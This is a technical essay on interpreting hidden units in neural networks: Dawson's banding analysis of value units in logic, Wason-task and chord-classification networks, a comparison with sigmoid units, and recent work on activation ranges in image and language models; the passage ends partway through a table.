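Peter Wason introduced the selection task in the 1960s, and Chater and Oaksford describe it as probably the most intensively studied task in its field. In an example from the HED Task Catalog's *Wason Selection Task*, four cards show A, B, 2 and 7. The solver has to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with an A on one side must have a 2 on the other.

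The right cards are A and 7. The A card breaks the rule if it does not have a 2 on the back, and the 7 card breaks it if it has an A on the back. The B and 2 cards cannot break the rule, because it sets no requirement for a B and allows any letter to be paired with a 2. In the terms used for the logic network, choosing A relies on modus ponens and choosing 7 on modus tollens.

Many people choose only A, or A and 2. They do better when the rule concerns everyday life, as *A Parallel Distributed Processing Network of Human Reasoning* notes.

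Jacqueline Leighton and Dawson published their study of the task in 2001. They trained three networks, each to give a different response: A alone, A and 2, or A and 7. When they analysed the hidden units, they found that the networks had specialized by the location of the cards. For instance, a particular set of hidden units detected the card to be chosen when it was in the first position.

This solution is less general than a rule that applies to any card. Four cards can appear in 24 orders, and a unit that detects an A in the first position does not detect one in the third. A conventional program could apply one test to each card in turn. The logic network had a similar limitation because it used separate inputs for the same letter in different parts of an argument.

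Leighton and Dawson also found no evidence that the common wrong answer, A and 2, was easier for a network to learn than the right one. People find the wrong answer easier, but the choice of value units may explain the difference. Two input bits could encode each card, with the first set to 1 if the card shows a letter and the second set to 1 if its symbol appears in the rule.

| Card | Shows a letter | Appears in the rule | Choose A alone | Choose A and 2 | Choose A and 7 |
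|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1 | 0 | No | No | No |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | No | No | Yes |

To choose A and 2, a unit only needs to copy the second bit. To choose A and 7, it has to respond when the two bits are equal, which is exclusive-or with the answers reversed. A single sigmoid unit cannot do this, but a value unit can, with weights of 1 and −1 and μ at 0. With this encoding, the right answer is therefore harder than the common wrong one for sigmoid units but not for value units. Leighton and Dawson may have encoded the cards differently. Still, a comparison with people would be more convincing if both kinds of unit gave the same result.

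### A chord network with three hidden units

The music networks best show how the weights produce the bands, because Dawson published all the weights of a small one. It classifies four types of chord. The simplest is the major triad, which has a root note, a second note four semitones above it and a third note three semitones above that. A semitone is the distance between neighbouring piano keys, counting the black ones. Adding a fourth note two, three or four semitones above the third note produces a sixth, a dominant seventh or a major seventh, respectively.

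The music network has 12 input units, one for each note of the octave, so every C activates the same unit, however high or low it is. It has three hidden value units and four output units, one for each type of chord. The training set contains the four types in all 12 keys, 48 chords in total, and the network learned them in 299 sweeps. The output should not depend on the key, so the chords C-E-G and D-F♯-A should produce the same answer.

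After training, the 12 notes had only four different weights in each of the first two hidden units, and two in the third:

| Notes | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, E, G♯ | 0.12 | −0.53 | −0.77 |
| C♯, F, A | −0.53 | −0.12 | 0.75 |
| D, F♯, A♯ | −0.12 | 0.53 | −0.77 |
| D♯, G, B | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The notes in each row are four semitones apart. If you start on C and go up four semitones at a time, you reach E, then G♯, then C again. Dawson calls such groups "strange circles", since music students rarely learn about them.

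Notes with equal weights have the same effect on a hidden unit. For example, C, E and G♯ are equivalent in unit 1. Notes with opposite weights cancel. If A and B sound together, unit 1 receives −0.53 and 0.53, which has the same effect as playing neither. In units 1 and 2, any two notes that are two, six or ten semitones apart cancel. In unit 3, all notes an even number of semitones apart are equivalent, and notes an odd number apart almost cancel.

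The next table gives the net inputs for the four chords with C as the root, calculated from these weights, followed by the activations that Dawson reports. The values of μ are 0, 0 and −0.03.

| Chord | Notes | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major triad | C, E, G | 0.77 → 0.16 | −0.94 → 0.06 | −0.79 → 0.16 |
| Sixth | C, E, G, A | 0.24 → 0.84 | −1.06 → 0.03 | −0.04 → 1.00 |
| Dominant seventh | C, E, G, A♯ | 0.65 → 0.27 | −0.41 → 0.59 | −1.56 → 0.00 |
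| Major seventh | C, E, G, B | 1.30 → 0.01 | −0.82 → 0.12 | −0.04 → 1.00 |

Moving a chord up two semitones reverses the sign of every weight in units 1 and 2. Their net inputs also change sign, but the Gaussian is symmetric about 0, so the activations stay the same. Moving the chord up one semitone swaps the activations of units 1 and 2 and leaves unit 3 almost unchanged. The 48 chords therefore produce only eight different combinations of activations, two for each type.

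Unit 3 can be understood from its bands alone. Its activation is 0.00 for all 12 dominant sevenths, 0.16 for all 12 major triads and 1.00 for the other 24 chords. Separating sixths from major sevenths also requires units 1 and 2, whose activations add up to 0.87 for every sixth but only 0.13 for every major seventh. An output unit with a weight of 1.2 from each of the three hidden units and μ at 2.24 would therefore turn on only for sixths.

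### Thirty-one bands for 12 types of chord

The larger chord-naming network in *Classifying Extended Tetrachords* has seven hidden units and distinguishes 12 types of four-note chord. Training usually took between 7,000 and 10,000 sweeps. Dawson lists 31 bands for the seven units. The bands of hidden unit 1 are the simplest because each band contains complete chord types, in all 12 keys.

| Band | Activation | Chords | Types |
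|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 24 | Augmented seventh, seventh flat five |
| B | 0.11 to 0.20 | 48 | Dominant seventh, minor sixth, minor-major seventh, added ninth |
| C | 0.99 to 1.00 | 72 | Sixth, minor seventh, major seventh, diminished seventh, suspended seventh, minor added ninth |

Dawson attributes these bands to the weights. Six notes, each two semitones from the next, have positive weights, and the other six have negative weights. In band A, all four notes of a chord come from the same set of six, so their signals don't cancel. In band C, two notes come from each set, so their signals cancel out.

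Every chord in band B has three notes from one set and one from the other, so the three bands correspond exactly to splits of 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2. The 3–1 split is enough to explain band B, and it is simpler than his explanation, which is based on pairs of notes six semitones apart.

The 1995 banding analysis would not have found this property, because the bands have no definite features. Each chord type appears in every key, so every note is on in exactly a third of the chords in each band, and no note is always on or always off. No two notes are always opposite, since one or the other would then have to be on in every chord, and each is on in only a third. No two notes always occur together either. Someone who knows the weights can still describe the bands in one sentence.

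Other units divide a single chord type between bands. Hidden unit 2 treats notes three semitones apart as equivalent, with weights of 0.79, −0.07 and −0.50 for the three resulting groups and μ at −0.13. A major seventh has two notes from one group and one from each of the others, so its activation depends on which group supplies two notes:

| Weight of the group that supplies two notes | Net input | Activation | Major sevenths |
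|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 4 |
| −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 4 |
| −0.50 | −0.28 | 0.93 | 4 |

Eight of the 12 major sevenths therefore fall in hidden unit 2's highest band, and four do not. A musician would see no reason for this division. Unit 2 divides five other chord types in the same way, and hidden unit 4 responds strongly to exactly the four chords of each type that unit 2 leaves out. Together the two units cover all 12 chords of each type, which a musician might have expected one unit to do.

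Hidden unit 7 was easier to describe. Its highest band contains all the diminished seventh, suspended seventh and seventh flat five chords. The notes of each of these chords form two pairs with opposite weights, so their signals cancel completely. Units 3, 5 and 6 had more complicated weights. Dawson could explain their bands by how closely the signals balanced, but most of these bands mixed several types of chord. He found no interpretable structure in the lowest band of unit 6, which held 98 of the 144 chords.

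Dawson counts four of the 31 bands as containing only one type of chord, but only three do. In one of the four, he lists two names for the same chord, since C, E, G and A form both a C sixth and an A minor seventh. He says the same of the dominant sevenths and minor sixths in another of the four, but these are different chords. A C dominant seventh consists of C, E, G and A♯, and no minor sixth chord has exactly those notes.

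Dawson shows how the network could still name a chord by finding the band the chord falls in for each hidden unit, then looking for a chord type that appears in all seven bands. In his first example, that type is the added ninth. Two units would have been enough to identify it, because band B of unit 1 contains only four chord types and the chord's band in unit 3 rules out three of them.

Dawson's second example is a dominant seventh, but according to his own list, all seven bands also contain minor sixths. The lists are too coarse to separate the two types because they give the types in each band but not their keys. The output units do not have this problem, since they receive the activations themselves. Dawson makes a similar point when he says that the output units do not literally look for types that the bands have in common.

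Repeated patterns also make some bands look fuller than they are. The 144 training patterns contain only 117 different sets of notes. Every sixth chord has the same notes as a minor seventh chord, the 12 seventh flat five chords use only six sets of notes, and the 12 diminished seventh chords use only three. For example, the four diminished seventh chords in the highest band of unit 2 are the same four notes under different names.

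### From circles of notes to waves

The weights of the small chord network also repeat at regular intervals. In order from C, the weights of hidden unit 1 are 0.12, −0.53, −0.12 and 0.53, and then they repeat. They are points on a wave that repeats every four semitones. Unit 2 has the same wave, shifted by one semitone, and unit 3 has a wave that repeats every two semitones. In the larger network, the weights of unit 7 also repeat every four semitones, and those of unit 2 repeat every three.

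The discrete Fourier transform is a standard way to describe a list of numbers as a sum of such waves. Applied to a chord, it measures how closely the notes follow each wave and where in the cycle they fall. Two units with the same wave, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, receive enough information for both measurements. Changing the key alters only the position in the cycle, so these measurements are a natural way to recognize a chord type in any key.

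Dawson's later work took up this idea. Dawson's *Curriculum Vitae* lists *Artificial neural networks solve musical problems with Fourier phase spaces* (2020), written with Perez and Sylvestre, and a 2023 paper by Perez, Dawson and two colleagues on how networks classify triads. The 2023 title describes the work as a way of "eluding Bonini's paradox". Another paper by Perez and Dawson was under review in August 2025. Its title is a question about whether the Fourier transform is something a network does or a tool for interpreting it.

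For the small chord network, the answer may be a bit of both. Its hidden units multiply the notes by the values of a wave and add the results, as the transform does. The transform keeps the sign of this sum, but the Gaussian removes it before the result reaches the output units.

### Where single bands were enough

Bands of single units were enough to detect a foul odour in the mushroom network, or a dominant seventh in the small chord network. In both cases, a unit's response matched a category that already had a name. For most other bands, the researchers needed more information. In the mushroom network with extra outputs, they used clustering because they were asking about the state of the whole hidden layer. For the chords, the weights were more useful because they showed regularities that were not obvious from the bands' members.

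Dawson writes in *Mind Body World* that some networks of value units have no bands. He thinks banding probably depends on both the network's architecture and how the designer represents the problem, and he describes it as only one of several tools for interpreting networks.

All three tasks had exact, discrete inputs. A note was either on or off, and a mushroom's odour was one of nine listed possibilities. Dawson also describes two networks of value units that estimated quantities, and in both the hidden units were accurate only in combination. One network estimated the distances between 13 cities in Alberta and had six hidden units. Each unit in effect placed every city along a line across the map, so cities that were far apart could end up close together on that line. The other network estimated the direction from one city to another, and some of its seven hidden units could resolve directions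 only to the nearest 180 degrees.

The group also worked with measured data. Dawson's *Curriculum Vitae* lists papers on networks that identified Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and networks that classified chickadee calls, but he uses neither as an example when he explains banding in *Mind Body World*.

A calculation with the small chord network suggests why measured data would be harder. If each of the 12 inputs varied randomly around its correct value of 0 or 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the net input of hidden unit 3 would have a standard deviation of about 0.26. Most major triads would then produce activations between about 0.04 and 0.46, instead of the usual 0.16. Some sixths and major sevenths would drop from 1.00 to below 0.5. The unit would still respond more strongly to sixths than to triads on average, but there would no longer be a clear gap between the two bands.

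## Why Gaussian units gave readable bands, and the test with sigmoid units

The networks for logic, family relationships, mushrooms and chords all used value units, so their bands could have come from the Gaussian activation function, from the tasks or from both. Berkeley wrote in 2000 that the banding method works specifically with value units because his group had designed it for them.

Two effects need explaining. A unit's activations gather in a few places instead of spreading along the plot, and the patterns that gather in one place often have definite features. One effect can occur without the other. For example, the parity unit with μ at 3 had a clear band at full activation, but the patterns in it had no definite features.

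### Explanations from Dawson's group

Piercey and Dawson linked the regularities to nonmonotonic activation functions, which rise over some inputs and fall over others. They wrote that networks with such functions often have hidden units regular enough to interpret. This helps researchers choose which networks to examine for bands, but it doesn't explain why the bands form.

McCaughan, Medler and Dawson (1999), in *Internal representation in networks of nonmonotonic processing units*, looked for a geometric cause of banding. They wrote that researchers had documented it well but had never formalized the properties that give rise to it. According to their abstract, the geometry behind the clusters distinguishes nonmonotonic units from sigmoid units by how they "carve up the input space".

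A sigmoid unit's activation is at least 0.9 for any net input 2.2 or more above θ, while a value unit reaches that level only when its net input is within 0.18 of μ. Strong activation therefore shows that a value unit's weighted sum is in a narrow range around μ, but gives only a lower limit for a sigmoid unit's.

Hidden unit 1 in *Classifying Extended Tetrachords*, for example, turns on when a chord has two notes with positive weights and two with negative weights. Its μ is −0.01, so a large positive or negative net input turns it off.

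Dawson's activations imply that the weights average about 0.39 in size. This is enough to estimate where the 144 chords would fall for a sigmoid unit with the same weights and θ at 0.

| Notes with positive weights | Notes with negative weights | Chords | Value unit | Sigmoid unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 0.00 | about 0.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 24 | 0.11 to 0.20 | about 0.69 |
| 2 | 2 | 72 | 0.99 to 1.00 | about 0.50 |
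| 1 | 3 | 24 | 0.11 to 0.20 | about 0.31 |
| 0 | 4 | 12 | 0.00 | about 0.17 |

The sigmoid unit would have five clear bands, two more than the value unit, but they would be harder to interpret because six of the 12 augmented seventh chords would fall at 0.83 and the other six at 0.17. Moving a chord up one semitone swaps the two sets of notes and so reverses the sign of the net input. The weights produced the bands in this unit, but the Gaussian made them match the musical categories because it gives the same output whichever sign the net input has. A network needs this if it has to name chords regardless of key.

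### Why activations gather into bands

If every input is either on or off, a unit can have only a limited number of net inputs, but that number may still be large. There are 495 ways to choose four notes out of 12, and if all 12 notes had unrelated weights, each choice would give a different net input.

Before training, the chord-naming network's random weights gave a different net input for each of the 117 sets of notes in the training set. All the activations lay between 0.6 and 1, and a plot of them would have shown a smear instead of bands. Training changed this by making some weights equal or nearly equal in size. In unit 1, notes six semitones apart have the same weight, so there are only six different weights, and these are similar enough in size for the chords to fall into three bands.

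The flat parts of the activation function also give different patterns similar activations. Suppose a unit's net inputs were spread evenly from −15 to 15, with μ or θ at 0. In a value unit, about 94% of the patterns would produce an activation below 0.1, and 1% would produce one above 0.9. In a sigmoid unit, about 43% would fall in each of these ranges. Large weights can therefore create a cluster at either end of the plot even when the net inputs vary continuously.

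Bands in the middle of the plot, such as the one at 0.54 in hidden unit 7 of the logic network, must come from net inputs that fall into groups. The Gaussian is steep there, so flat regions cannot explain them. Net inputs can also form groups in a sigmoid unit. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described a network in which two binary inputs passed through a single sigmoid hidden unit. The unit took four separate activations, about 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, one for each input pattern. It could not just turn fully on or off, because there was no other hidden unit to help keep the four patterns apart.

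### An invented unit with four inputs

To see what the Gaussian adds, it helps to give the two kinds of unit the same weights and compare them on every possible pattern. The following unit is invented, and its weights are set by hand. It has four binary inputs, a, b, c and d, with weights of 2, −2, 1 and −1. Both μ and θ are 0, so the net input is

net = 2(a − b) + (c − d)

The 16 patterns give seven different net inputs:

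| Net input | Patterns | Value unit | Sigmoid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

The value unit has three bands. The four patterns at 1.00 are those in which a equals b and c equals d, so that band has two binary definite features. In the six patterns at 0.04, c always differs from d, and in the six near zero, a always differs from b.

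All seven of the sigmoid unit's bands have definite features. For example, in both patterns at 0.88, a is on, b is off and c equals d. The sigmoid unit is therefore at least as readable as the value unit at this point, so neither bands nor definite features require a Gaussian.

The value unit's lower two bands are also only 0.04 apart. A researcher who marked them as one band would get 12 patterns with no definite features.

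### What happens when the weights grow

Multiplying all four weights by five changes the comparison. The patterns keep their order, but their net inputs are now at least 5 apart.

| Unit | Activation | Patterns | Definite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value unit | 0.00 | 12 | None |
| Value unit | 1.00 | 4 | a equals b; c equals d |
| Sigmoid unit | 0.00 to 0.01 | 6 | None |
| Sigmoid unit | 0.50 | 4 | a equals b; c equals d |
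| Sigmoid unit | 0.99 to 1.00 | 6 | None |

The value unit's high band has not changed, but its other two bands have merged into a zero band without definite features, as in several hidden units of the logic network. The sigmoid unit has lost most of its detail because its curve is so flat at both ends that three different net inputs now produce nearly the same activation.

The sigmoid unit's middle band still has both features, but only because θ is exactly 0. If θ were 2.5, the activation for the band's four patterns would be 0.08, while the lowest six patterns would stay near zero. On a plot from 0 to 1, a researcher could easily read all ten patterns as a single band, which would have no definite features.

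The value unit also depends on its μ. With μ at 2.5, halfway between two of the possible net inputs, its activation would be practically zero for every pattern, and it would contribute nothing to the network. With μ at any of the seven possible net inputs, the unit would turn on only for the patterns with that net input, and each of the seven groups has definite features. So with these weights, any value unit that contributes to the network has a readable high band. A sigmoid unit with large weights merges all the groups above its threshold, and the features that distinguish them disappear.

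### Equality and inequality

The inputs in this example can be read as two binary numbers. The first has the digits a and c and equals 2a + c. The second has the digits b and d and equals 2b + d. Before the weights are multiplied by five, the net input is the first number minus the second. The value unit turns on when the numbers are equal, whereas the sigmoid unit turns on when the first is larger.

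Two numbers are equal only when all their digits match, so every pattern in the value unit's high band has a equal to b and c equal to d. The first number can be larger in two ways. Either a is on and b is off, whatever c and d are, or a equals b while c is on and d is off. The pattern 1001 meets the first condition and 1110 meets the second, but they differ in three of their four bits.

The difference grows with the number of inputs. If 14 inputs represented two seven-digit binary numbers, a value unit that turned on when the numbers were equal would do so for 128 of the 16,384 possible patterns. A sigmoid unit that turned on when the first number was larger would do so for 8,128 patterns, which have far less in common.

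*Artificial Neural Networks and Music* quotes Todd's 1989 claim that hidden units typically compute "some complicated, often uninterpretable function of their inputs". The sigmoid unit in the example computes a simple function, since "the first number is larger" completely describes its high band. It looks uninterpretable only because definite features do not include comparisons of size.

Whether a comparison of size is useful depends on the task. The logic network used two bits for each letter and had to detect when two letters were the same, so it was natural for its hidden units to detect equality. The relative size of two letters' codes had no meaning in this task. In a task about which of two quantities is larger, the sigmoid unit would have the more natural interpretation.

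### Why a sigmoid's end bands lack binary features

The four-input example follows a general rule. If the training set contains every possible pattern of binary inputs, neither the highest nor the lowest band of a sigmoid unit can have a binary definite feature.

To see why, suppose two bits were always equal in the highest band, where one pattern, P, has both bits on and another, Q, has both off. Reversing the second bit in each pattern subtracts that bit's weight from P's net input and adds it to Q's, so the sum of their net inputs stays the same. P and Q were both above the lower edge of the band, so at least one of the altered patterns must be too, and so belongs to the band. But the two bits differ in both altered patterns, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for bits that are always opposite, and for the lowest band.

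With only two inputs, this is the exclusive-or problem. *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks* points out that a single straight line can separate the true cases from the false ones for 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs, all except exclusive-or and its complement. These two are exactly the functions that a binary definite feature describes.

The argument does not rule out unary features. A sigmoid unit with one large weight and several small ones in effect copies a single input, and that input is constant within each of the unit's end bands. The argument also does not apply to bands in the middle of the plot, which have an edge on each side, as a value unit's high band does in net input.

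It also fails when patterns are missing from the training set, since the altered patterns may be among them. For example, the connective code in the logic problems uses 11, 01 and 10 but never 00. A sigmoid unit that turned on only for 11 would have a low band in which the two bits were always opposite, because no problem had both bits off. The logic problems cover only 576 of the 16,384 possible patterns, so a sigmoid network trained on them could have more binary features than the general rule suggests.

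### Why the weights have to match

An equality among inputs gives a value unit a readable band only if the weights are suitable. If the weights in the example were 1, −1, 1 and −1, input a could cancel d as well as b. The high band would then contain six patterns, including 1001, and would have no definite features.

Small mismatches can also break up a band. Suppose the original weights of 2, −2, 1 and −1 became 1.9, −2.2, 0.8 and −1.1. The four patterns that had an activation of 1.00 would now have these activations:

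| Pattern | Net input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1100 | −0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0011 | −0.3 | 0.75 |
| 1111 | −0.6 | 0.32 |

The pattern 1110, in which c differs from d, would have an activation of 0.46, which falls between two bands. With weights five times as large, the same mismatch would turn the unit off for every pattern in the table except 0000. A sigmoid unit's end bands are much less sensitive to such changes. With the larger weights, the six patterns in its high band would stay above 0.9 and the six in its low band below 0.01.

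This may be why trained value units have such regular weights. If a task requires the same answer for 0000 and 1111, a mismatch in a value unit's weights moves one of these inputs down the side of the curve. The output is then likely to be wrong, and training corrects the weights. In a saturated sigmoid unit, the same mismatch hardly changes the output, so training does little to remove it.

The equal weights in unit 1 of the chord-naming network fit this explanation, but they don't establish it. The chord task is the same in all 12 keys, and this symmetry might produce equal weights in a sigmoid network too. Training both kinds of network on the same chords and comparing their weights would show how much the Gaussian contributes.

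### When one band contains two kinds of pattern

The Gaussian gives the same activation at equal distances on either side of μ. This was useful in the chord-naming network, but in other cases it combines patterns that have little in common. If μ is 1 in the four-input example, with the original weights, net inputs of 0 and 2 both produce an activation of 0.04. The resulting band contains the four patterns in which the two numbers are equal and two patterns in which a is on and b is off. The only definite feature these six patterns share is that c equals d. A sigmoid unit with the same weights and θ at 0 would separate the two groups clearly, with activations of 0.50 and 0.88.

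The example is also unusually tidy because it has so few inputs. Twenty binary inputs with unrelated weights could produce more than a million different net inputs. If these covered a range of 20, neighbouring values would be about 0.00002 apart on average, too close for anyone to see a gap. A training set with only a few hundred of the possible input patterns might still show gaps, but new patterns could close some of them.

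Dawson's group mostly used small sets of binary patterns, in which gaps are easy to see. Many of these sets also contained every problem the designers had defined, such as all 12 types of chord in all 12 keys. Such sets suit banding analysis whatever activation function the network uses.

### Berkeley and Gunay's sigmoid networks

Berkeley later tried the method on sigmoid units, which he had excluded in 2000. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a $106,000 grant for an "Artificial Neural Network Analysis Project", which ran from 1998 to 2001. It also lists a 2000 conference paper with Gunay and Maida whose title calls value units "a flawed foray into non-monotonicity", which suggests that he already had doubts about them. In November 2001, he, Gunay and Sekhri gave a talk, "A Band on Slope", on banding analysis in sigmoid networks.

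Berkeley and Gunay published *Conducting Banding Analysis with Trained Networks of Sigmoid Units* in *Connection Science* in 2004. Dawson cites it in *Classifying Extended Tetrachords* when he writes that value units frequently have bands, "although in some cases" other kinds of unit may have them too. He had built much of his research on value units, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate what sigmoid units could do.

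The citation supports only the conclusion that banding does not require a Gaussian, which the four-input example also suggests. It does not establish how often sigmoid units have bands, or whether those bands have definite features as often as a value unit's do. Both facts are needed to judge how much the Gaussian matters in practice.

Medler, Dawson and Kingstone's 2005 lesion study provides some indirect evidence, because they labelled hidden units in a sigmoid network trained on the logic problems. If the network used the original connective code, one unit's label (IF...THEN and OR) covers the two connectives with the second bit on, and another's (IF...THEN and NOT BOTH...AND) covers the two with the first bit on. Each unit would then have done little more than copy one input bit. A sigmoid unit's end bands can have this kind of feature even in a complete training set.

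A single bit can explain both sigmoid labels, but two units are too few to show a general tendency. One of the two labelled units in the value-unit network also responded to IF...THEN and NOT BOTH...AND, so value units can copy single bits too.

### How sigmoid units can detect an equality together

A network of sigmoid units can still detect that two letters are the same, but it needs more than one hidden unit. In the four-input example, one sigmoid unit could turn on when the first number is larger and another when the second is larger. The numbers are equal when both units are off.

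Suppose the first unit has weights of 10, −10, 5 and −5, the second has the same weights with their signs reversed, and θ is 2.5 in both.

| Comparison | Patterns | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number larger | 6 | 0.92 or more | practically 0 |
| Numbers equal | 4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Second number larger | 6 | practically 0 | 0.92 or more |

In each unit's plot, ten patterns lie near the bottom and six near the top, and neither group has a definite feature. A researcher can see the equality only by looking for patterns in the low band of both units.

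The logic network's "rule" for modus ponens came from collecting the definite features of each band in a combination. That procedure would find nothing here, because neither low band has definite features. The researcher would first have to find the patterns that the two bands share, then calculate the features of those patterns.

The k-means method in Gunay's manual is better suited to this case because it uses all the hidden units together. With three clusters, it should separate the four equal patterns from the two groups of six. The equal patterns would then have both features of the value unit's high band, although no single sigmoid unit represents them.

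Gunay's software can also plot the net inputs instead of the activations. In the four-input example, this gives the same seven columns for both kinds of unit, however large the weights are, and every column has definite features. But the output units receive only the activations. If a sigmoid unit's activations for two columns are 0.9999 and 1.0000, the columns may be easy to interpret even though the difference between them has practically no effect on the network's answers.

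### A fair comparison of the two kinds of unit

To measure what the Gaussian contributes, a researcher could train many value-unit and sigmoid networks on the same problems, mark the bands by one fixed rule, and count how many patterns fall in bands with definite features. Counting patterns would be better than counting bands, because a sigmoid unit with large weights might have only two bands and a value unit might have nine.

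The number of hidden units would also matter. The single hidden unit that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described had to use intermediate activations to distinguish four patterns. With two hidden units, each could have copied one input bit and stayed near 0 or 1. A sigmoid network with few hidden units may therefore have more bands in the middle of its plots, where binary features can occur even in a complete training set. Dawson's practice of using as few hidden units as possible could have made his networks easier to read whichever activation function he chose.

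Comparing networks with equal numbers of hidden units would not be entirely fair either. A single value unit can detect an equality, while sigmoid units may only do so in combination, so the minimum size for a sigmoid network could be more than a value-unit network needs. Training both kinds at the same size, and each at the smallest size that learns the task, would help separate the effect of the activation function from the effect of having few hidden units.

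## Reading ranges of activation in present-day networks

Researchers have also assigned separate meanings to different ranges of a single unit's activation in large image and language networks. These ranges usually have no gaps between them, unlike the bands in the 1995 plots. Silencing activations in one range tends to worsen the network's answers related to that range's meaning, as well as some unrelated answers.

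### What is different about a large network

Dawson could plot a hidden unit's response to all 144 chords in his training set. Nobody can plot a unit's response to every possible input to a language model, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, Qwen 3.5-4B, a fairly small model, has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, which allows about 15 quadrillion three-token sequences. Researchers can therefore plot only a sample of a unit's activations, and more text could produce activations that fill any gap between them.

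Definite features do not carry over directly either. A photograph has no input bit for "street", so researchers label the inputs and look for the label that best fits each level of activation. The result depends on which labels they have.

Most present-day language models are transformers. For every token, each layer of a transformer passes on a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers often treat each number as a unit and call it a neuron or a dimension.

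Many of these units are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues looked for such units in GPT-2, an older language model, in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025). For each category of text, they listed the 30% of neurons with the largest average activation, ignoring sign. The lists for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. This is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than it sounds, because a neuron with a large activation for all text would be on both lists.

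### Five clusters in image networks

Work on image networks used to focus on the strongest activations. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used a threshold to turn each unit's activations into "on" or "off". They then searched for a formula, built from labels with AND, OR and NOT, that matched the "on" regions. The usual threshold kept only the top 0.5% of activations.

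La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, extended the method to the rest of the activation range. They mainly studied the last layer of ResNet18, an image-recognition network, using photographs with labelled regions. Each unit has an activation for every position in a photograph. They sorted a unit's non-zero activations into five clusters by k-means, and searched for the formula of up to three labels that best fitted each cluster. They scored each formula by dividing the area it shared with the cluster by the total area the two covered.

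| Cluster | Average score | Units with an "unspecialized" formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest activations) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest activations) | 0.09 | 0% |

The formulas with the best scores were the least informative. These unspecialized formulas, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", fit so much of any photograph that they score well whatever the unit does. La Rosa and colleagues identified them by running the procedure on untrained networks, where every cluster received an unspecialized formula.

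The lowest cluster resembles the zero band of a value unit. Closeness to zero seems to be what matters, because in a network whose activations could also be negative, the unspecialized formulas were concentrated in the middle cluster.

In some units, higher clusters had more specific meanings. The formulas for unit 455 described streets in increasingly specific settings. In other units, the clusters covered different subjects. Those of unit 368 included windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things somewhere in their range. Mu and Andreas had found unrelated responses in 31% of units when they considered only the highest activations. Both figures depend on what the researchers counted as unrelated.

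Unit 455 may measure how strongly a region looks like a street, rather than have separate meanings. Its weaker activations would then come from the edges of streets and from things that resemble streets. Lower activations did often come from the surroundings of the object that produced the higher ones. A single scale would explain unit 455 well, but it is a less plausible explanation for windmills and closets.

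K-means divides activations into clusters whether or not there are gaps between them, so the clusters are not evidence of gaps. La Rosa and colleagues chose five clusters because a larger number mostly repeated the same formulas and lowered the scores. To test the formulas, they hid everything in a photograph except the regions that a formula described, and compared the unit's activations before and after. The average similarity was between 0.53 and 0.68 for the five clusters, where 1 means that the pattern of activation did not change. This tests what causes an activation, not how the network uses it, although they also mention preliminary experiments in which the network used several ranges to make its decisions.

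*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) applies the procedure to several image networks and two sets of labels, again with five clusters.

### One peak or several

A jittered density plot of a typical language-model neuron would probably show a single cloud of dots. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) plotted activations from attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens. Most neurons had a single peak close to zero. A minority had other patterns, including one neuron with two peaks, both away from zero. Pochinkov et al. do not report how large this minority was.

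They also suggested that the peak is a neuron's default level, and that the neuron departs from it when the input contains something relevant. To test this, they fixed half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B at constant values. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with each neuron held at its peak, 49.7% with each held at its mean and 48.0% with each held at zero. Using activations from random inputs instead lowered accuracy to between 18% and 27%. In an image transformer, the choice between peak, mean and zero made no significant difference.

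Activations with a single peak may still have different meanings at different levels. Haider and colleagues separated the activations by the topic of the text and found that each topic's activations roughly followed a Gaussian curve. (This Gaussian describes how often each activation occurs, whereas in a value unit the Gaussian is the activation function.) In Llama-3.2-3B, between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons passed their test for this shape, depending on the data set.

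The test is lenient, though, because it allows the cumulative distribution to differ from a Gaussian's by up to 10 percentage points. An equal mixture of two Gaussian groups whose means are three standard deviations apart would pass, with a difference of only about 6 points, even though its plot has two peaks. Most neurons probably don't have this shape, because their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, averaged between 3.2 and 4.0 in Llama, compared with about 2.0 for such a mixture and 3 for a Gaussian.

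The next table shows how far apart two topics must be before a plot reveals them, assuming that both are equally common and have Gaussian-distributed activations with the same standard deviation, σ. The last column gives the share of one topic's activations that lie within 2.5σ of the other topic's mean, the range that Haider and colleagues assign to a topic.

| Distance between means | Peaks in the combined plot | Density midway, compared with the peaks | Share inside the other topic's range |
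|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1 | – | 93% |
| 2σ | 1 | – | 69% |
| 3σ | 2 | 64% | 31% |
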